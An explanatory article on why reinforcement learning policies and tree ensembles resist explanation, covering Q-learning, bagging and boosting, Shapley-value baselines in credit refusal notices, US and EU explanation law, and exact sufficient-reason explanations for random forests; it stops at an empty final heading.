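# Why reinforcement learning policies and ensemble models are hard to explain

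## What makes learned policies and combined models hard to explain

Machine learning fits a model to data instead of having a person write the rules. People can read some of the resulting models. A decision tree with three questions, or a points table for loan applications, shows how it reaches an answer. Reinforcement learning policies and ensembles are two common kinds of system that are hard to read in this way. A policy is a rule for choosing one action after another to collect a high total reward. Game-playing programs and robot controllers use reinforcement learning, as does part of the training of chatbots. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, and ensembles of decision trees are a standard choice for tabular data such as credit records.

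Reinforcement learning policies and ensembles are hard to explain partly because of their size and partly because of how they work. A policy chooses an action for its effect on what happens later, so a description of the present situation leaves out much of the reason for the choice. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, and someone who reads every model may still not know the rule that the whole ensemble follows.

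### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment. At each step, the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation, such as the pieces on a board or a patient's blood pressure and lab results. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. A sequence of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can specify one action or give each action a probability.

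Training tries to raise the return, the total reward the agent collects over time. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so that the return from time t onward is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it makes a reward worth more the sooner the agent reaches it. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 that reaches a reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of 0.86, compared with 0.84 after 17 steps. The factor also sets how far ahead consequences matter. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, while with γ = 0.95 and ten decisions a second, the horizon is about two seconds.

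The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act optimally just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

In a two-step task with discount factor γ = 0.9, an agent can choose A, which gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, or B, which gives nothing now but leads to a state where the next step gives a reward of 10. Then Q(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and Q(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent chooses B. Ranking every feature of the starting state by influence could still miss the reason, which is a reward in a state the agent has not yet reached. The discount factor is also part of the reason, because with γ below 0.1 the agent would choose A for the same rewards.

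No agent starts out with these numbers. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, builds them up from experience. When action a in state s has brought reward r and led to state s′, the algorithm corrects the stored value by a rule that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives in its usual form:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

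With α at 0.5 and every value starting at 0, the first try of A moves Q(A) to 0.5. The first try of B leaves Q(B) at 0, because B itself pays nothing and the state it leads to still has a value of 0. The agent then collects the 10, which raises the value of that later step to 5. A now looks better, and an agent that always took the highest-valued action would stick with A and never discover that B is worth more, so training has to include some deliberate exploration. On the second try of each, Q(A) rises to 0.75 and Q(B) to 2.25. The third try of B raises Q(B) to 4.5, and with more practice Q(A) approaches 1 and Q(B) approaches 9.

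Training stores only the number 9. The entry doesn't record the reward of 10 or the step on which it arrives, and an action that earned a reward of 9 immediately would have the same entry. So even with full access to a perfect table of Q-values, a reader can see which action is best but not what rewards it leads to or when they arrive.

Sometimes an agent's current observation only partly explains its action. An agent in a maze may see only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door can occur in many places that each call for a different action. *Reinforcement Learning* calls this perceptual aliasing. A common remedy is to give the agent an internal memory that it updates with each observation, so that its action depends on what it saw earlier as well as what it sees now.

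### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several base models. It typically takes a vote for a yes-or-no question, and an average or sum for a number. The base models are often decision trees, which apply a series of tests to an input ("is income above 30,000?") to reach an answer.

Voting reduces error when the base models are right more than half the time and make mistakes on different cases. Suppose three models are each wrong 30 percent of the time, independently of one another. The probability that at least two are wrong, and so the majority is wrong, is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. With 21 such models, it falls below 3 percent. This improvement depends on independence, because if all the models made the same mistakes, the vote would still be wrong 30 percent of the time. Voting can also increase error, as when three independent models are each wrong 60 percent of the time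 and their majority is wrong 64.8 percent of the time. *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* states the condition for voting to help as error rates below one half, with errors that are at least somewhat uncorrelated.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a way to get different models from a single data set, introduced by Leo Breiman in 1996. In the procedure described in the lecture slides *Ensemble Learning*, many base models are each trained on a new set of R examples, drawn with replacement from the original R. Some examples therefore appear more than once in a set and others (about 37 percent, when R is large) not at all. The ensemble then takes the majority vote of the models' predictions, or the mean or median if the predictions are numbers. Bagging helps most with unstable learners, such as decision trees, whose results change a great deal when the data change a little. This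 instability is also a reason to interpret a single tree with some care, since a slightly different sample could have produced a different tree and a different explanation of the data.

A random forest adds another source of variety by letting each split in each tree use only a random selection of the input features. If each model's prediction has variance σ² and any two predictions have correlation ρ, the average of n models has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Adding models shrinks only the second term, so shrinking the first requires making the trees less alike.

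Boosting builds trees in sequence, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. Suppose an apartment is worth 100,000 and the first tree predicts 80,000. The second tree trains on the shortfalls and outputs 15,000 for this apartment. A third trains on what is still missing and outputs 4,000, so the model's prediction is the sum, 99,000. (AdaBoost, an early boosting method, has a similar effect by giving extra weight in each round to the examples that earlier models got wrong.) Boosted trees are in one respect harder to interpret than the trees in a forest. Each tree in a forest predicts the answer itself, but the 15,000 above is a correction to another tree's prediction and can't be interpreted without it.

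Three trees with one test each are enough to show what combination does to reasons. Imagine a lender that decides applications by majority vote among these:

- an income tree, which approves anyone earning more than 30,000;
- a payment tree, which approves anyone with no missed payment in the past year;
- a job tree, which approves anyone who has held the same job for two years.

Anyone can read each tree, which checks a single fact. The vote approves applicants who meet at least two of the three conditions, a rule that appears in none of the trees. Income decides every case in its own tree, but in the vote it makes a difference only for applicants who have either a clean record or a steady job, but not both.

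The rule "at least two of three" can be stated in one sentence only because each tree tests a single fact and no two trees test the same one. Practical ensembles are rarely this simple. A forest of 500 trees, each ten tests deep, can contain more than half a million tests, many of them on the same features at different cut-off points, and then no simple tally describes the vote.

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001), who also developed random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but called them good, not great, predictors. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, but did not consider the F a reason to give them up. He argued that statisticians had committed themselves almost entirely to models that assume how the data arose, and were missing more accurate methods that treat the mechanism as unknown.

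### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

People call a system opaque for several reasons, which call for different remedies. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three. First, a company or agency may keep its model secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. Second, the code may be public but mean little to anyone without the training to read it. Third, the model may combine its inputs in such a complex way that even the specialists who built it, and who can see every number in it, cannot follow how it reaches an answer.

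A refused loan applicant may well face all three at once. Disclosure rules can deal with secrecy, and education or expert help can deal with a lack of skill, but neither does much about complexity, the subject here. Publishing the lender's 500-tree forest would not make it any easier to follow.

### What deep reinforcement learning adds

A table of Q-values works for a handful of states. A game screen has far more possible states than any table could hold, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function made of layers of simple arithmetic units whose many numerical weights are adjusted gradually during training. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two main designs. A deep Q-network takes in the state and outputs a Q-value for every action. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the action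 probabilities directly, so the finished policy need not contain any Q-values. Both designs use the same weights for every state, so a person can't point to a single entry behind a decision, as they could with the two-step table.

The delay between an action and its outcome can grow as tasks get longer. A game can run for thousands of steps before the agent loses, and the action that lost it may have come much earlier. Some methods therefore look for the steps that mattered. StateMask, one of the methods Cheng and colleagues describe, trains an additional network alongside the agent. This network picks steps at which to replace the agent's action with a random one, while trying to keep the final reward the same. Steps where the replacement does not change the reward count as unimportant, and the rest are candidates for the steps that decided the outcome. This helps locate when a decision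 was made but does not explain what made it good or bad.

An agent's reward is not enough to explain its actions, because the reward does not determine the behavior that training produces. Suppose the exit of a maze is in the top right corner throughout training. A policy of finding the exit and a policy of going to the top right earn the same return there, and an observer can tell them apart only in a maze with its exit somewhere else. A person also cannot infer a unique reward by watching an agent, even a perfect one, because Saulières reports methods that replace a reward function with a simpler one without changing the optimal policies.

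The way training data is produced can also make a policy hard to explain. A loan classifier learns from a file that exists before training starts, but an agent that learns online produces its own data by acting, and its actions depend on what it has learned so far. After one round of the two-step task, an agent without exploration would have evidence only about A. Explaining the final policy would therefore require the earlier policies too, since they determined what data the agent collected. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this dependence by training on a fixed record of trajectories from other decision-makers, which suits settings such as healthcare where trial and error is dangerous. But it introduces the difficulty of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a policy would do from data produced by other people's decisions.

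### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for a single decision, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across its inputs. For the three-tree lender, "refused because of low income and a short time in the job" is a local explanation, and "at least two of three conditions" is a global one.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A readable model, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, shows directly how it decides. A post-hoc explanation is produced for a finished model that people cannot read. One kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Shapley values, a well-known example, average an input's effect over every order in which inputs could be added. Another kind is a surrogate model, a readable model trained to imitate the opaque one.

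A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes, so it can be wrong. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the decision, and matching the model's outputs does not guarantee it. In the training mazes, a surrogate that heads for the exit would predict every move of an agent that actually heads for the top right corner, but it would give a false explanation of those moves. People would probably find that explanation convincing, so whether people are convinced is weak evidence of faithfulness.

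Researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful by removing or disturbing the pixels, states or data points it marks as critical and checking whether the agent's performance drops, as Cheng and colleagues describe. Removing the parts marked unimportant should change little. The test is sensible, but its result can be hard to interpret. A game frame with a patch missing may look like nothing the agent met in training, so performance may drop because the frame is unfamiliar, regardless of what the patch contained. Cheng and colleagues also point out that when a method learns which states matter from a set of old trajectories, its quality depends on that set, and it is a poor guide to states outside it.

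### What the explanation methods aim at

There is no agreed way to sort the methods for explaining reinforcement learning. In a survey of papers up to 2024 (journal version October 2026), Saulières sorts them by what they try to explain.

| Target | What the method accounts for | Works | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The agent's behavior as a whole | 176 | Policies in readable form (88) |
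| Action | One choice in one state | 90 | Importance of the state's features (54) |
| Sequence | A particular run of states and actions | 13 | Comparison with an alternative sequence (6) |

The numbers add up to more than the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, because some works appear under two targets and the counts include work that was meant to improve performance and happened to produce something readable. Of the 88 works on readable policies, 54 learn a readable policy from the start and 34 fit a surrogate, most often a decision tree, to an opaque policy. The other policy-level works include summaries of an agent's behavior through selected examples and attempts to make the environment's states, rewards or dynamics easier to understand.

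The action-level works are directly relevant to the choice between A and B. More than half of them rank the features of the current state, and 32 of those use saliency maps, which are heat maps over an image that mark the regions with the most effect on a network's output. Only 31 works explain an action by its expected outcomes, such as the states it is likely to lead to or the kinds of reward it should bring. Those are the methods that could show someone the 10 that B leads to. Feature rankings can expose an agent that relies on the wrong part of the screen, but on their own they don't explain what an action was meant to achieve.

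Sequences have received by far the least attention, which is odd because reinforcement learning exists to handle them. Saulières supposes that this habit comes from work on classifiers, where methods explain either a single decision or the whole model. That seems plausible, since a classifier has no trajectory and methods built for classifiers have no obvious way to explain one.

Cheng and colleagues divide the field differently, into methods that look for important features, important states or influential training data, and models that people can read directly. The training data category is useful for an agent that generates its own experience, because researchers can ask which past episodes shaped the policy. One approach estimates how the model would change if a given training example were given more weight or removed.

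Many explanation methods for reinforcement learning have had little testing. Saulières found that 55 of the 238 papers compared their explanations with those of another method for explaining reinforcement learning, and 55 ran a user study, so at least 128 did neither. Some of those may have checked faithfulness in other ways, but more than half of the papers provide no direct evidence that their explanations improve on existing ones or help anybody understand an agent.

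## Boosted trees in lending and the reasons given to refused applicants

Lending is one of the few settings where the law makes someone explain a model's decision to the person it affects. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, and European law gives people a right to information about automated credit decisions. Nobody can find the reasons for a refusal by reading an ensemble of several hundred trees, so lenders often take them from a feature attribution.

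### How far lenders use boosted trees

Few public figures on lending cover boosted trees alone. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), a factsheet from a US research group, lists XGBoost, a software library for boosted trees, as one of the most popular machine-learning techniques for credit decisions. Large banks and online lenders are increasingly adopting machine learning, bank-account data or both, while smaller lenders have had mixed reactions. FinRegLab has found that adoption of machine-learning models is most advanced in credit cards and unsecured personal loans.

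Boosted trees were the most common type of model in the Bank of England's survey of 118 financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). They made up 32 percent of reported uses of AI, compared with 10 percent for transformers, the design behind language models. That share includes work such as fraud detection and insurance, so it does not show how many loans are decided using boosted trees.

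Evidence from the euro area is closer to lending but comes from very few banks. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI's impact on banking*, after workshops with 13 banks in 2025, that models based on decision trees were the main type used for credit scoring. They warned against generalizing, and supervisors had picked the 13 from banks that already used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. According to the annex, ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring, about 67 percent of the large banks that reported having such a system in production. That implies that only about 15 of the roughly 110 large euro-area banks under direct supervision had reported one.

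At the banks in the workshops, staff generally used the model to help them decide, but decisions on small retail loans were sometimes fully automated. According to the annex, "human in the loop" could mean as little as having someone explain the decision to a customer who asked.

### How hundreds of trees produce one score

A credit model usually predicts the chance that an applicant will default. Boosted trees don't add up probabilities, because the sum could exceed 1. They add log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment:

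F(x) = b + η [ f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x) ]

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x)))

The starting value b is the same for everyone. Each fₘ(x) is the number stored in the leaf that applicant x reaches in tree m, and the learning rate η scales it down. If b is −2.94, the starting chance of default is 5 percent. Trees that add 1.5 in total raise it to 19 percent, and a further 1.5 raises it to 51 percent. The same contribution can therefore raise the chance of default by 14 percentage points or by 32, depending on the rest of the application.

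The learning rate is also why no single tree contains a complete reason. Suppose that, on the training data, applicants with both a high income and no arrears (overdue payments) should get 4 extra points. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. With η = 0.1, the first tree to capture the pattern adds 0.4 of a point, the next adds 0.36, and so on. Even if every later tree captured exactly the same pattern, it would take 22 trees to add 90 percent of the 4 points and 44 to add 99 percent. Real trees use slightly different income cut-offs and also test other inputs, so the pattern is spread in fragments across the model.

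Some lenders constrain the model before training, while others explain it afterwards. A common constraint is monotonicity, which might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2025) compares XGBoost models with and without such constraints on records from Lending Club, a US online lender, to see how the constraints affect performance and who gains or loses credit. A monotonicity constraint prevents absurd reasons for refusal, such as earning too much, but it leaves interactions between variables in place, and these make even a model with two trees hard to explain.

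### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, published a formula in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to model predictions in 2017 under the name SHAP, with inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

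The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the change in output from adding i to S.

To use the formula, someone has to decide what it means for an input to be unknown. The simplest choice is to replace the unknown input with a baseline applicant's value. For example, a lender might use a model with two trees and approve anyone who scores at least 2. One tree adds 2 for a high income, the other adds 4 for a high income with no arrears, and each adds 0 otherwise. An applicant with a low income and arrears scores 0, so the lender refuses them.

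The baseline for comparison with this applicant is someone with a high income and no arrears, who scores 6. Changing income first takes the score from 6 to 0, and changing arrears after that leaves it at 0. Changing arrears first takes it from 6 to 2, and changing income then takes it from 2 to 0. Income therefore accounts for −6 in one order and −2 in the other, an average of −4. Arrears accounts for 0 and −4, an average of −2.

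If the baseline is instead a person with a high income and arrears, the starting score is 2. Both people have arrears, so only the change in income affects the score, lowering it to 0 in either order. Income gets −2 and arrears gets 0, so arrears is no longer given as a reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

Lenders often average over many baselines instead of choosing one. For example, a lender might use 100 past applicants, of whom 50 have a high income and no arrears, 20 a high income and arrears, 10 a low income and no arrears, and 20 a low income and arrears. The last two groups score 0, like the refused applicant, and add nothing to either value.

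| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no arrears | 6 | −4 | −2 |
| High income, arrears | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Average over all 100 applicants | 3.4 | −2.4 | −1.0 |

People who favor Shapley values often cite Shapley's proof that only this formula meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Interchangeable players get equal shares, and a player who never makes a difference gets nothing. When two games are added together, each player's shares add too. The proof is sound, but it assumes v has already been chosen. Every row of the table meets all four conditions, so the proof gives a lender no basis for choosing which row to send to the applicant.

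### TreeSHAP and correlated inputs

A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion subsets of inputs, and computing exact Shapley values is intractable for many kinds of model. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Lee published in 2018, uses the structure of trees to compute them quickly. The fourth condition lets it treat each tree separately and add up the results. In the example with the baseline of 6, the first tree gives income −2, and the second gives income and arrears −2 each, so the totals are again −4 for income and −2 for arrears.

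The contribution of a leaf four tests deep depends on at most four inputs. The algorithm avoids listing every set of inputs by counting, as it moves down the tree, how many sets of each size lead to each branch. Its running time grows with the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 16 leaves each and a depth of four, that product is 128,000.

TreeSHAP has two versions, which differ in how they handle an unknown input. When a tree splits on an unknown input, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. The interventional version fills in the unknown input with values from a background set of applicants, regardless of the known inputs.

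The path-dependent and interventional versions can give different results when inputs are correlated, as income and arrears are among the 100 applicants. For an applicant with a high income and arrears, when only the income is known, the path-dependent version uses the share of high-income applicants without arrears (50 out of 70, or 71 percent), while the interventional version uses the share of all applicants without arrears (60 percent). The value assigned to arrears is then −2.4 in the path-dependent version and −2.2 in the interventional one.

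That gap is small, but the principle behind it can matter more. Suppose a model uses only income and gives 6 points for a high one, and suppose high earners always have a high card limit and low earners, who are half of all applicants, always have a low one. A low earner scores 3 below average. The interventional method assigns all −3 to income. A fully conditional method, which fills in income with what the card limit suggests about it, gives −1.5 to each, so it blames a card limit that the model never uses. (Path-dependent TreeSHAP only approximates the conditional method and would give the card limit zero here, because no tree tests it.)

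Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland argued in 2019 that explanations should account for correlation between inputs, because filling in inputs independently tests the model on people who barely exist, such as high earners with tiny credit limits. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Lundberg and Lee replied that the right choice depends on the purpose. Interventional values describe what the model does, while conditional values describe relationships in the data. On loan data, changing the inputs ranked highest by interventional values lowered the predicted risk more than changing those ranked highest by conditional values.

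Interventional values seem the better choice for a refusal notice, since a lender shouldn't name a factor that its model ignores. Conditional values may be better for checking for discrimination. If a model uses postal code as a stand-in for ethnicity, interventional values give ethnicity exactly zero, while conditional values can reveal the link.

### From attributions to a notice

To turn attributions into reasons, a lender typically sorts the inputs by how much they lowered the score, merges closely related ones, takes the top few, and matches each to a standard phrase. US rules include a sample form with phrases such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The notice omits the attribution values and the baseline.

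The official commentary on those rules lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. One acceptable method picks the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. Both methods suit a points table, in which every factor has its own score. A boosted model has no such scores until an attribution method creates them, and the comparison group the lender chooses then serves as that method's baseline.

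In the two-tree model, the people who just pass have a high income and arrears, so the first method gives income as the only reason. The second method gives both income and arrears. With a high income, the applicant would have passed despite the arrears, but clearing the arrears alone would have left the score at 0. Arrears do lower scores in this model, so the second notice isn't false, but it is bad advice because it could lead someone to pay off debts in the hope of an approval that would not follow.

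### Tests of agreement and honesty

Over half of the firms in the British survey used three or more explanation methods. The Bank of England reports that, among firms using AI, 72 percent used some ranking of feature importance and 64 percent used Shapley values. A firm that uses several methods has to decide what to do when their explanations conflict.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations in their work. They then ran six attribution methods on four data sets, including a German credit file, and measured how often two methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. The methods often disagreed. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, most had no principled way to choose between them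 and did things like going with a favorite method.

Four of those six methods rely on gradients, which trees do not have, so the comparison for boosted trees is between SHAP and LIME. LIME makes slightly altered copies of an applicant, runs them through the model, and fits a simple model to the results. Because the alterations are random, two runs can give different answers. TreeSHAP gives the same answer every time for a fixed model and background set, although the choice of background set is still arbitrary. This repeatability is an advantage when an applicant or a court asks for the calculation again.

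Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, or whether any of them is. Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó of the Bank of Spain therefore created artificial credit data in which they knew which inputs mattered. In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (2022), they trained opaque models on the data and checked whether SHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles an input and measures the loss of accuracy, found those inputs. SHAP did better, though the results varied considerably with the data and the model. This supports SHAP as a guide to a model as a whole, but is weaker support for using it in a notice about one person, where the explanation depends more on the baseline.

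*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, tested whether a dishonest lender could hide discrimination from these methods. The researchers built a classifier that decided real cases by race or gender. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP query a model with artificial inputs that don't look much like real people, so the researchers added a detector that identified those inputs and passed them to a harmless model. In one data set, of 1,000 German loan applicants, the hidden rule judged applicants by gender. The attack hid the rule from LIME almost completely and from SHAP less reliably.

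An auditor with the actual model could defeat this trick, because TreeSHAP works on the trees themselves and a detector placed in front of them would be visible, but an applicant never has the model. A lender may also be able to shape its reasons without a hidden detector, simply by choosing the baseline. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail when the two sides have opposing interests, because many explanations are defensible and the party with the model chooses among them. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, cites that argument in its list of limits and also notes that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

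Defenders of the methods also have evidence from lending. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a Stanford University team led by Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested commercial and open-source tools on consumer credit models. They checked whether changing the inputs a tool had flagged moved the prediction more than changing other inputs. Some tools passed, even on complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything. So an honest lender that tests its tool can probably name inputs that matter to the model. That is a lower standard than giving the one true reason for a refusal, which may not exist when inputs interact.

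### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to notify applicants of a refusal, which the law calls an adverse action. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

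The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these duties to opaque models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), it took the position that a lender could not use a complex algorithm if that kept it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders had to be able to check their accuracy. A law firm pointed out in a note on JD Supra that lenders that bought their models from others had the same duties. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not rely on the sample form's phrases when those did not give the reason accurately and specifically.

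The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the bureau as calling the withdrawals "not necessarily final", but the bureau also decided that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime. Lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, because the Act, Regulation B and its commentary do not depend on the circulars. However, there is no longer a federal statement that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from giving those reasons, or that they must check post-hoc explanations for accuracy.

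In the European Union, the main duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data.

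The court suggested that a company might meet that duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

Shapley values do not provide the kind of answer the court suggested. For the two-tree applicant, a suitable answer would be that a high income would have led to approval and that clearing the arrears alone would not. The lender could not work this out from the values −4 and −2 and would have to rerun the model with changed inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also think that such statements may suit ordinary customers better than a technical account.

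Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. The organization that made the decision must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an unofficial copy of the text, gives August 2, 2026 as the article's start date.

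That date has not formally changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, until December 2, 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in the postponed sections, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before those rules apply. Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance* states that the whole Act has applied since August except for the obligations specific to high-risk systems, which doesn't settle the question.

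The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems in use before the December 2027 date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reads the exemption the same way. A bank's current scoring model could therefore stay outside Article 86 for years. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, so a person refused credit in late 2026 has a firmer claim under data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

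### The case for accepting less explanation

Financial supervisors also care about explanation, because a bank that misjudges its borrowers can fail. In their guidance on model risk, they generally expect banks to understand and challenge the models they use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that an opaque model in an important role will probably receive a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements. Banks would then have to explain the most about the models that are hardest to explain. Applied strictly, the guidance could rule out some of the most accurate models.

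They propose letting banks trade some explainability for performance, under conditions. A developer would first have to justify a complex model against simpler ones over a range of scenarios. If the complex model was clearly and significantly better, and fell only slightly short of the standard for explanation, a supervisor could allow it with safeguards. These would include repeated stability tests, some by outsiders, continuous monitoring, human oversight, and automatic cut-offs in extreme conditions. For critical uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. Where a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, the proposal would restrict it to certain kinds of exposure or set a stricter minimum on the result.

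The argument depends on the complex model predicting more accurately. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have questioned whether complex models always do so compared with readable ones. Their proposal handles this doubt reasonably well, since it requires the bank to demonstrate the gain each time. It also assumes that banks understand their models well enough to supervise them. In the British survey, 34 percent of firms reported a complete understanding of the AI they used, while 46 percent reported only a partial one, largely because they had bought it from others.

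The safeguards protect banks better than they protect applicants. Stability tests and cut-offs can catch a model that is going wrong across thousands of loans, and fewer bad loans may well mean cheaper credit for other borrowers. But they don't help an applicant find out why the lender refused. The paper recognizes that customers need simple explanations and a way to complain, but the flexibility it proposes concerns supervisors' rules. A bank with a waiver from those rules would still have to give its applicants specific reasons under US law, or an intelligible account of the procedure under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

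## Finding an exact reason for a random forest's decision

Shapley values depend on the baseline that a lender chooses. Other methods look for explanations that are certain to be true of the model. These explanations need no baseline, and anyone who has the model can check them, but they can require a lot of computation. Checking one takes little work on a single decision tree, but on a forest the work can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

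### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

The lender's forest, which decides by majority vote among an income tree, a payment tree and a job tree, is small enough to work through by hand. Each condition is recorded as 1 if the applicant meets it and 0 if not. Someone with a high income, no missed payments and a steady job has the input (1, 1, 1) and gets three votes for approval.

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. High income and no missed payments form one, because at least two trees vote to approve whether or not the job is steady. High income alone is not enough, since an applicant with the input (1, 0, 0) gets only one vote. Any two of the three features suffice, so an applicant with all three has three equally short reasons for approval, and the model provides no basis for choosing among them.

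A contrastive explanation is a set of features that would alter the decision if changed. Changing one feature of (1, 1, 1) doesn't flip the vote, because two votes for approval remain, but changing any two does. For an applicant with the input (1, 1, 0), the only sufficient reason is high income together with no missed payments, and losing either one leads to a refusal.

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, because otherwise someone could keep the whole reason fixed and still flip the decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) states that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Programs can use this to compute all the minimal explanations of one kind from those of the other.

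### Why the paths through a forest are not enough

A person can explain a single tree's decision by reading the path from the first test to the leaf. A forest has no such path, as Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*. The obvious substitute is to combine the paths from all the trees that voted with the majority. This explanation is correct, but it can include many features that don't affect the forest's decision.

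*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) uses a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease. One patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain, and the first and third trees vote yes. For this patient, the first tree tests arteries and chest pain, and the third tests circulation and chest pain. Circulation is irrelevant, though, because if it were good, the third tree would test the arteries instead, and blocked arteries also lead to a yes there. Blocked arteries and chest pain are therefore enough for the forest to predict heart disease.

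To check whether fixing certain features guarantees a decision, a program has to look at branches that the patient never took. In a single tree, it can check whether all the leaves that the fixed features still allow give the same answer. In a forest, a leaf of one tree may require good circulation while a leaf of another requires poor circulation, so no patient can reach both. The program therefore has to find out whether a single patient could reach enough opposing leaves to change the vote.

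### What the vote adds to the cost

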